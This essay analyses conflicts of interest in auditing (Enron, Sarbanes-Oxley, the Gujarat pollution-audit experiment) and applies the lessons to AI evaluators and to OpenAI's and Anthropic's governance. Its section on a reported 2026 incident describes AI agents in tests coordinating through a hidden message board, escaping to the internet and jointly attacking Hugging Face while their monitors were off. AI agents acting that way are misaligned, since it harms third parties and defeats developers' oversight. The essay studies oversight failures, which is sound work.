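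Andersen was not more careful, even though *L* was the entire firm. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that a partner's career can depend on a single client even when the firm's survival does not. They also doubt that a distant and uncertain penalty can outweigh the immediate reward of keeping a client happy. The incentive to be careful had also weakened in the years before Enron's collapse. A 1995 law had reduced accounting firms' liability in securities fraud cases, which lowered *L*. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits, which raised *F*.

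The SEC tried to restrict these services in 2000. The firms lobbied hard, and 46 members of Congress called or wrote to the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, to question his plan. Enron's chairman also sent Levitt a letter defending Andersen's double role. Moore and colleagues recount that Andersen's lead audit partner at Enron actually wrote it. Levitt settled for a rule that let the consulting continue as long as companies disclosed the fees, and he later called this the biggest mistake of his tenure.

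### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* in July 2002. The SEC wrote detailed rules to implement the Act's provisions on auditors and summarised them in *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (SEC, 2003).

Congress banned auditors from selling nine kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, internal auditing and legal work. The bans lower *F*, and several also stop auditors from checking their own firm's work. Auditors can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it. The SEC also barred audit partners from earning pay for selling other services to their audit clients, which lowers *F* for the individual partner.

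The lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews the work must leave the account after five years and stay off it for another five. Other senior partners rotate after seven years and stay off for two. Rotation limits how close a partner can get to a client and how much her career can depend on it. But the accounting firm can keep the client indefinitely, so its *F* barely changes.

Under the cooling-off rule, a firm can't audit a company if someone who oversees the company's financial reporting worked on the audit team during the previous year. One year is short, and the rule doesn't cover junior jobs or jobs outside financial reporting. Moore and colleagues thought the restrictions were far too weak because auditors at all levels so often join their clients.

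The Act also took the hiring decision away from managers. An independent committee of the board now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, according to EY (2017), itself one of the large audit firms. This should lower *q*, because managers can no longer dismiss an auditor themselves for criticising their accounts. The committee must also approve any other services from the auditor in advance, with a small exception, and the company must publish what it pays for each type of work. But Enron had an audit committee too, and managers keep most of their influence if the committee never contacts the auditor directly.

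Finally, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes violations. Its inspections raise *p* and its penalties raise *L*. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through compulsory fees, and an audit firm can't choose a more lenient inspector. The board is still adjusting its methods, and Prickett (2026) reports in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that it has created five specialist enforcement units.

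### Changing the firm as well as the partner

The European Union went further. Since 2016 it has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, generally after ten years. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

Firm rotation reduces *F*, but unevenly. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from a client and has to leave after ten years. It still has $18 million at stake after the first audit and $2 million after the ninth. At the tenth, it has nothing left to lose unless it hopes to sell the client something else later. Another firm will also soon look at the same books, which gives the outgoing auditor a reason to be careful throughout.

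Moore and colleagues favour a fixed term of perhaps five years, during which the client cannot dismiss the auditor. Critics of rotation say a new auditor doesn't know the client and may miss things. Moore and colleagues think this worry is overstated, but they acknowledge that the studies available in 2006 disagreed about whether mandatory rotation helped or harmed audit quality.

It is also hard to tell how much the American reforms improved audits. Some of the studies that Moore and colleagues cite found that high consulting fees biased auditors' judgement, while others found no such effect. They also concede that the evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality was only indirect. More recently, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported better results at the six largest US firms. That is encouraging, but the results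 depend on which audits the inspectors choose and how they grade them. Two months earlier, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) had described the chairman's plans to overhaul the inspection programme.

The accounting scholar Mark Nelson thought the profession deserved more trust and that reformers should collect more data before acting. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had used arguments like his to protect a profitable system. The effects of reform are hard to measure, partly because Sarbanes-Oxley introduced many changes at once across the whole country, with no group of similar companies kept under the old rules for comparison.

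### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change how auditors were hired, paid and checked. Their study had a comparison group. They knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

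From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

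The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
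4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Random assignment and central payment bring *q* close to zero, because the plant cannot dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee. Rechecks raise *p*, and an auditor who reports inaccurately also risks losing the accuracy bonus.

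Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked plants under the old system, which let them compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
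| Rechecked readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, compared with 59% in the rechecks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some inspection firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the reform did not simply attract more honest firms. The remaining cluster of reports just under the limit suggests that some false reporting continued.

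About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the reformed plants had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also made the gap look larger, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

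The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which remained far from compliance. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit faced little risk of closure even when their emissions were reported honestly. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

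Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts also support each other, because a flat fee does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment doesn't help much if the auditor can take a bribe with little risk. The old system's three-year limit had not prevented false reports, so rotation without effective checks was not enough there.

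Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that two years is a short test and that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which plant. J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, also describes the fall in pollution as 28%, which sounds larger than 0.21 standard deviations.

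### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and many countries' financial rules rely on it. An agency that gives a harsh rating risks losing the work of rating that borrower's next bond.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to bias. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger *F*. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted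 later downgrades.

Neither study was a randomised experiment, so companies that bring in a lot of business might differ in other ways. But in the second, other staff at the same agency judged the same securities, so it is hard to blame the ratings team's errors on a lack of information.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that they would charge issuers upfront. Issuers could no longer see a rating before deciding whether to pay for it, but they could still take their next bond to another agency. Charging investors instead has its own problems, because investors who already hold a bond may not want it downgraded either.

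### Bias without intent

The inequality describes an inspector who knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Moore and colleagues argue that most compromised auditors instead come to believe their own reports, through a gradual process they call "moral seduction".

Research in psychology supports parts of the argument. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to notice evidence for it and to examine evidence against it more critically, even when they are trying to be fair. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This matters for auditors because the client prepares the accounts and the auditor only has to approve them. Moore and colleagues propose that auditors make their own assessments instead.

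Small concessions can also accumulate. One year, Tarn might accept a slightly generous definition of "refusal" in Pellworth's tests. Questioning a looser definition the next year would mean admitting the first was a mistake. By the third year, Tarn might be defending a test it would have rejected at the start, and nobody there would remember deciding to lower the standard. Moore and colleagues describe a similar slide for auditors, but offer it as a hypothesis about Enron, not an established account.

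In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman examined whether such bias persists when people are rewarded for being objective. Participants' affiliation with an interested party influenced their judgements even when they had clear incentives to be accurate. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

This seems to conflict with the Gujarat results, where changing the incentives changed the reports a great deal. The most likely explanation is that many Gujarat auditors were knowingly inventing numbers. Rechecks and penalties should work well against that, but they may work less well on an auditor who sincerely thinks a doubtful accounting method is acceptable. For her, preventing the close relationship from forming probably matters more.

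Unconscious bias also makes a conflict hard to prove afterward. At the SEC's hearings in 2000, the accounting industry argued that nobody had identified a single audit that consulting work had tainted. Moore and colleagues reply that auditors who don't know they are biased won't leave incriminating emails. This is a fair point, but it also means that a lack of evidence in a particular case can't show whether the audit was biased.

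Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it shows outsiders where to look, but it may not improve the advice. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers became more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knew about the conflict. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, describe this as a "moral license" to be selfish, since the adviser has given fair warning. Recipients also struggle to judge how far to discount the advice. If Tarn disclosed that Pellworth provides 60% of its income, a reader still wouldn't know whether to double Tarn's estimate of the danger or accept it.

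Moore and colleagues also discuss a more radical idea from the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, which is to let insurers hire the auditors. A company would buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The insurer would lose money if the auditor missed something, so it would have a strong reason to want problems found. Investors could also judge how risky the accounts were from the price of the insurance.

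### Where the comparison with AI fails

Financial auditors check accounts against established accounting principles. Those principles leave room for argument, as Enron showed, but competent auditors know which rules they are arguing about. Pollution is even simpler to audit. In Gujarat, the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods.

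AI evaluators have no comparable set of agreed standards. Suppose Tarn makes 200 attempts to get dangerous help from Pellworth's model and succeeds 4 times. A second evaluator, with different prompts and a different definition of dangerous help, succeeds 22 times. A reader can't tell from these numbers alone whether Tarn went easy on a client or the second team is better at tricking models.

Some of the reforms therefore transfer to AI better than others. Random assignment, central payment and bans on other services reduce *q* or *F* without requiring anyone to know the right answer. Rechecks and accuracy bonuses are harder to apply, because a false pass is hard to catch when nobody agrees on what should pass. Vague standards also leave inspectors more room for honest self-deception. The Gujarat package relied on both kinds of reform, so either kind alone might not have worked.

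Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors who can do much the same job. Gujarat had 42 licensed audit firms in the first year of the experiment. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, and learning to test a new lab's systems takes time. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution once the regulator was likely to learn how much they really emitted. An honest report on an AI model will have much less effect if the people who receive it can't delay the model's release or don't want to.

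## Can OpenAI's Foundation oversee a company run by nearly the same board?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns roughly a quarter of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and appoints its board. A committee of the Foundation's board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can stop the release of a model, for example after a bad test result. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who should be overseeing the company are also responsible for its success as a business.

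### Control and wealth

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed limiting the nonprofit to charitable work, with no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pushed back. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed after a year of review to keep the nonprofit in charge, and Delaware did not object to the new structure. The restructuring closed in late October 2025.

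The Foundation's control and its wealth come from different shares. Its Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or weaken the Class N shares. The Foundation's wealth comes from ordinary shares, which made up 26% of the company at the restructuring and were then worth about $130 billion. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

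Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove them. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the deal, explains that removal takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the Foundation sold its shares, the directors it appoints would lose this protection.

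The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its latest tax filing valued its holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets. The total has probably grown since. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at about $190 billion if all of that money bought new shares.

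### What the attorneys general required

The main conditions appear in the Delaware announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

1. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
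2. The SSC stays with the Foundation. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if a model is within the risk thresholds OpenAI has set.
3. The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board and committee meetings.
4. Within a year, a second Foundation director must also have no seat on the company's board.
5. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
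6. The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

The mission-only rule is the most unusual of these because, on safety, directors don't balance competing interests as a public benefit corporation's directors normally do. The rule also covers SSC members. In law, this removes much of the tension between the two boards, because a director who sits on both must serve the same mission on both when deciding safety questions.

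It is harder to say what the rule forbids in practice. A director could sincerely believe that a three-month delay would give a less careful rival the lead, or that revenue from the new model would pay for safety research. Both arguments appeal to the mission and also favour the shareholders. Because the rule excludes only one reason for releasing a model early, a director who wants to do so can usually find another.

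The mission is also vague. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, and he thinks this will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He may be too pessimistic, because the Delaware announcement describes the mission as including safe development, and the company must publish and follow a charter that lists long-term safety among its principles.

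The SSC's powers are partly secret. They come from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 and from a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither document. News reports such as Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) say the committee has final authority over releases, which is a fair reading of the conditions. But outsiders don't know whether the committee must approve a risky internal test or a military contract.

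Some of the detailed safeguards are weaker than they look. The chair is entitled to the information the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else on safety that reaches that board. If managers keep a problem from the company's board, the chair has no right to hear about it either. UOP's outside directors had the same problem when they approved a merger without seeing the study that mattered. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, but one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer.

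### The committee's record

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman as one of the committee's four leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September. Its chair is now Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and researches AI safety.

The best evidence that the committee does anything is Kolter's own testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

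The committee's two delays partly answer an earlier complaint. When the restructuring closed, the critic Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the company. But OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the committee wanted fixed. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

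Not every delay comes from the SSC. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The SSC may have insisted on this decision, approved it or only been told about it, and there seems to be no public information showing which. If managers made the decision alone, it reflects well on them but isn't evidence about the committee.

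Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that research and safety were the company's job, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's other job. That may read too much into his answer, since the question was about research, and a board can oversee safety without employing researchers. But his description does leave out the nonprofit's power to halt any of the company's releases.

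The critics have a stronger point about staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they work on grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation oversees the company full time, and SSC members are part-time directors. The critics rate the resources condition as "potentially noncompliant", though they acknowledge the agreement on staff and services is not public.

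Under the conditions, the committee may borrow the company's employees instead. They would know the models well. But an employee who briefs the SSC on whether her department's safeguards work is judging her colleagues' work, and sometimes her own. Afterwards, she returns to the same managers. Enron's audit committee also relied on what managers and auditors chose to tell it.

OpenAI's safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework, is also out of date. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. It predates the restructuring, so it does not reflect the SSC's place in the Foundation or the SSC's power to stop a release that the framework's thresholds allow. It also does not specify safeguards for "critical" capabilities, which were to be written before any model reached that level. OpenAI then judged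 that its Astra models might have critical hacking ability, and had to work out the safeguards while already training the models. It paused some of that work and promised in August 2026 to update the framework.

### The second independent director

In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Each joined the Foundation and company boards at the same time, so neither meets the condition for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board.

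The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. In his government role, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

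Christiano is unusually blunt for a board appointee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. That is a sensible request, since his own work on the committee will mostly happen in private. He has some old ties to OpenAI from his years there, but it would be hard to accuse him of playing down the danger.

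The appointment may not have satisfied California's exact wording, though the point is slightly pedantic. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up their company seat. Delaware's version specifies only the number of such directors, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review published on the deal's first anniversary, accepts that Christiano's arrival met the requirement.

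Because the Foundation added a person instead of moving one, nobody left the company's board. Six votes make a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, so Kolter and Christiano need the votes of four directors who also sit on the company's board. The conditions bar only the SSC's chair from the company's board. Any committee members other than Kolter and Christiano must come from the nine directors who sit on both boards.

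### The missing report

The company's first annual report on its mission would answer some of these questions, but it had not appeared by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and it does not seem to have come out by early December, just over thirteen months after the restructuring. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year may come some time after the year ends, though that argument is harder to make after such an eventful year.

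Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to define "safety and security", list the occasions when the SSC used its powers, and explain how the committee learned of serious incidents. The report could include all of this without helping hackers or competitors much. But the conditions don't clearly require it, and a favourable account of the company's good works might count as a report on progress towards the mission.

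### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the most serious known test of this arrangement. The table lists the main events of 2026, most of them compiled by Not For Private Gain from OpenAI's own accounts and press reports. The agents were copies of OpenAI's models working on tasks on their own.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents in separate test environments start leaving each other messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team notices that month but does not understand the significance. |
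| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation. They advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it and wipes the message board as a side effect. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
| Mid-July | Agents regain access to the internet, and about 700 of them take part in an attack on Hugging Face lasting roughly two and a half days. |
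| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible. |

By a strange coincidence, Kolter's testimony about the two delays also dates from May 12.

People at OpenAI therefore had warning signs for two months. They knew by late June that an evaluation was producing suspicious activity, and they resumed evaluations three days after agents had crashed a server. OpenAI says they did not learn that the agents were attacking another company until after Hugging Face had reported the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

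Almost nothing is known about the SSC's role. OpenAI said in July that the committee would oversee the company's investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the messages in May, the warning in June or the crash in July, or whether the committee had any say in restarting the tests.

Each possible answer points to a different weakness. If the engineers told neither board, the composition of the boards made no difference, and the problem was how the company reported concerns to them. If the company's board knew, all the Foundation's directors at the time, except perhaps Kolter, also knew, and the question is why they did not act. If the SSC knew and let the tests continue, it either misjudged the risk or lacked the expertise to assess it.

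The SSC's best-known power, its veto over releases, would have prevented nothing in the table, because all of it happened before OpenAI released the models. The SSC also has a broader remit over "model development and deployment", which on a natural reading would have let it insist on monitoring the tests. But its handful of part-time directors would have had to know that the monitors were off before they could ask OpenAI to turn them on.

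Not For Private Gain rates the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of this and other incidents. The evidence doesn't quite support that rating. The rule concerns what directors consider, and a bad outcome can't show that they considered the shareholders. Careless engineering, overconfidence or hurry could have produced the same events, and the hurry might or might not have been about money. Agents at Anthropic and Meta, whose boards are quite different from OpenAI's, also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, though those incidents were less serious and a contractor's mistakes contributed to them.

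California's attorney general takes a harsher view, and in November 2026 the state sued both the company and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation, and that it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. To show how serious the danger is, the state's lawyers quote a sentence about "irreversible loss of control" and attribute it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in Christiano's statement about joining the board.

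### Shared directors and a rich Foundation

The shared directors and the Foundation's wealth, which critics often discuss together, create separate conflicts of interest, and fixing one would leave the other in place.

Shared directors would be a problem even if the Foundation owned no ordinary shares. Like Pellworth's directors, shared directors may have to review for the Foundation what they have already approved for the company. The Foundation's strongest general power is to dismiss the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people who hold that power would be dismissing themselves or their fellow company directors. If the company and the Foundation disagree about how many staff the SSC needs, the Foundation's board decides, and most of its members are also responsible for the company's costs.

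The shared directors could even end the arrangement. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also company directors, decides whether to give up the Class N shares. It would have to warn California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, which would give the state time to object or sue.

The Foundation's wealth would be a problem even if none of its eleven directors had ties to the company. If a long delay to an important model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose $9.5 billion on a stake of $190 billion. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, puts the grants the Foundation approved over the preceding eight months at $1 billion. A director who cares only about curing diseases might mind a $9.5 billion loss more than a selfish director would.

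The mission-only rule seems to bar SSC members from weighing the effect of a delay on the Foundation's endowment, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder. Few directors would break this rule deliberately. But they would still know about the endowment, and the research on auditors suggests that people with a stake in a conclusion tend to be easily persuaded of it.

The warrant adds another incentive because it pays only if the share price rises tenfold in 15 years, an average of 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed when the public would be better off with caution. A single three-month delay makes little difference over 15 years, so the concern seems overstated for most decisions. It would be more serious if the price were just short of the target late in the period, when a risky release might be the only way to reach it.

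More Foundation-only directors would reduce the board overlap but leave the endowment just as dependent on OpenAI's success. Selling the ordinary shares would reduce that dependence but not the overlap, and it would make it easier for the remaining shareholders to remove directors they thought cared too much about the mission, because the Foundation could no longer vote against their removal.

### Does the overlap help?

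There is a reasonable case for having some of the same people on both boards, because the company's directors routinely see its budgets, launch plans and contracts. A charity board with no shared members would depend on whatever the company's managers sent it, and might spend its meetings trying to work out what the company was doing.

Shared directors may also find it easier to carry out their decisions. In November 2023 the old nonprofit board dismissed Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. A board with closer ties to the staff and investors might have been able to enforce the dismissal, but it might also never have dismissed him.

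The argument about information is the weaker of the two, because Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without being directors. If observers get the same papers and hear the same discussions, the Foundation can be well informed without sharing nine directors with the company. Observers do miss informal conversations, and a right to attend is less useful to someone with another full-time job. More staff would help with that in a way that more shared directors would not.

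The point about authority is harder to answer. An independent overseer is not much use if the company ignores her. Ebrahim replies that it is hard to see how directors who sit on both boards can oversee themselves. Not For Private Gain makes the same criticism more gently, accepting that directors may act entirely in good faith but doubting that even the most conscientious could consistently keep the two roles apart. If they end up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them means little.

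Both sides have a point, but neither explains why the boards must overlap so much. Three or four shared directors could bring most of the knowledge and relationships while leaving the majority of seats to people who serve on only one board. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 what safeguards would protect the Foundation's independence.

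### Who can enforce the conditions

The Foundation owns far more than the 2% that a shareholder needs to sue a public benefit corporation's directors over its mission. But the Foundation's board would have to authorise the suit, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company, so they would be suing themselves.

In practice, enforcement falls to the attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that either state could in principle step in if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. To do that, the state would have to learn what the committee knew and why it voted as it did. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year, but nothing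 about these meetings is public.

Other critics want California to reopen the question of conflicts of interest. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to review, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight. Bonta is responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets, but if he wins his lawsuit over Hugging Face, any penalty the Foundation has to pay will come out of those assets.

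## Does Anthropic's trust separate oversight from ownership?

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in separating oversight from ownership. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. None of the four trustees in office in October 2026 was also a director, so they could dismiss directors without losing board seats of their own. But Anthropic's founders both run the company and own about a tenth of it, and they control half the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

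### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who designed the trust, explains that they started with a public benefit corporation and added a trust to choose some of its directors. At most public benefit corporations, the shareholders elect the whole board, so they can replace directors who give the public's interests more weight than the shareholders want.

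The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. This share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Anthropic amended the filing within about a week to add text on AI safety, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The company went public on November 19.

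The trust has five seats, and one was empty in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

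Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Because the terms are short, trustees can easily replace a colleague when her term ends. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the founders' involvement could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

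Trustees reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so they have a financial reason to keep their seats. This conflict is much weaker than the one created by owning shares, because a trustee's pay doesn't fall if a model comes out three months late.

### The founders' share

Seven of Anthropic's founders own a holding company, the Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic can't dilute that vote by issuing more stock. An eighth founder, Ben Mann, is not part of the group, as Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

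No single founder controls the Class F share. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary Class A shares. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, would need two of the other five founders to agree with them for a majority.

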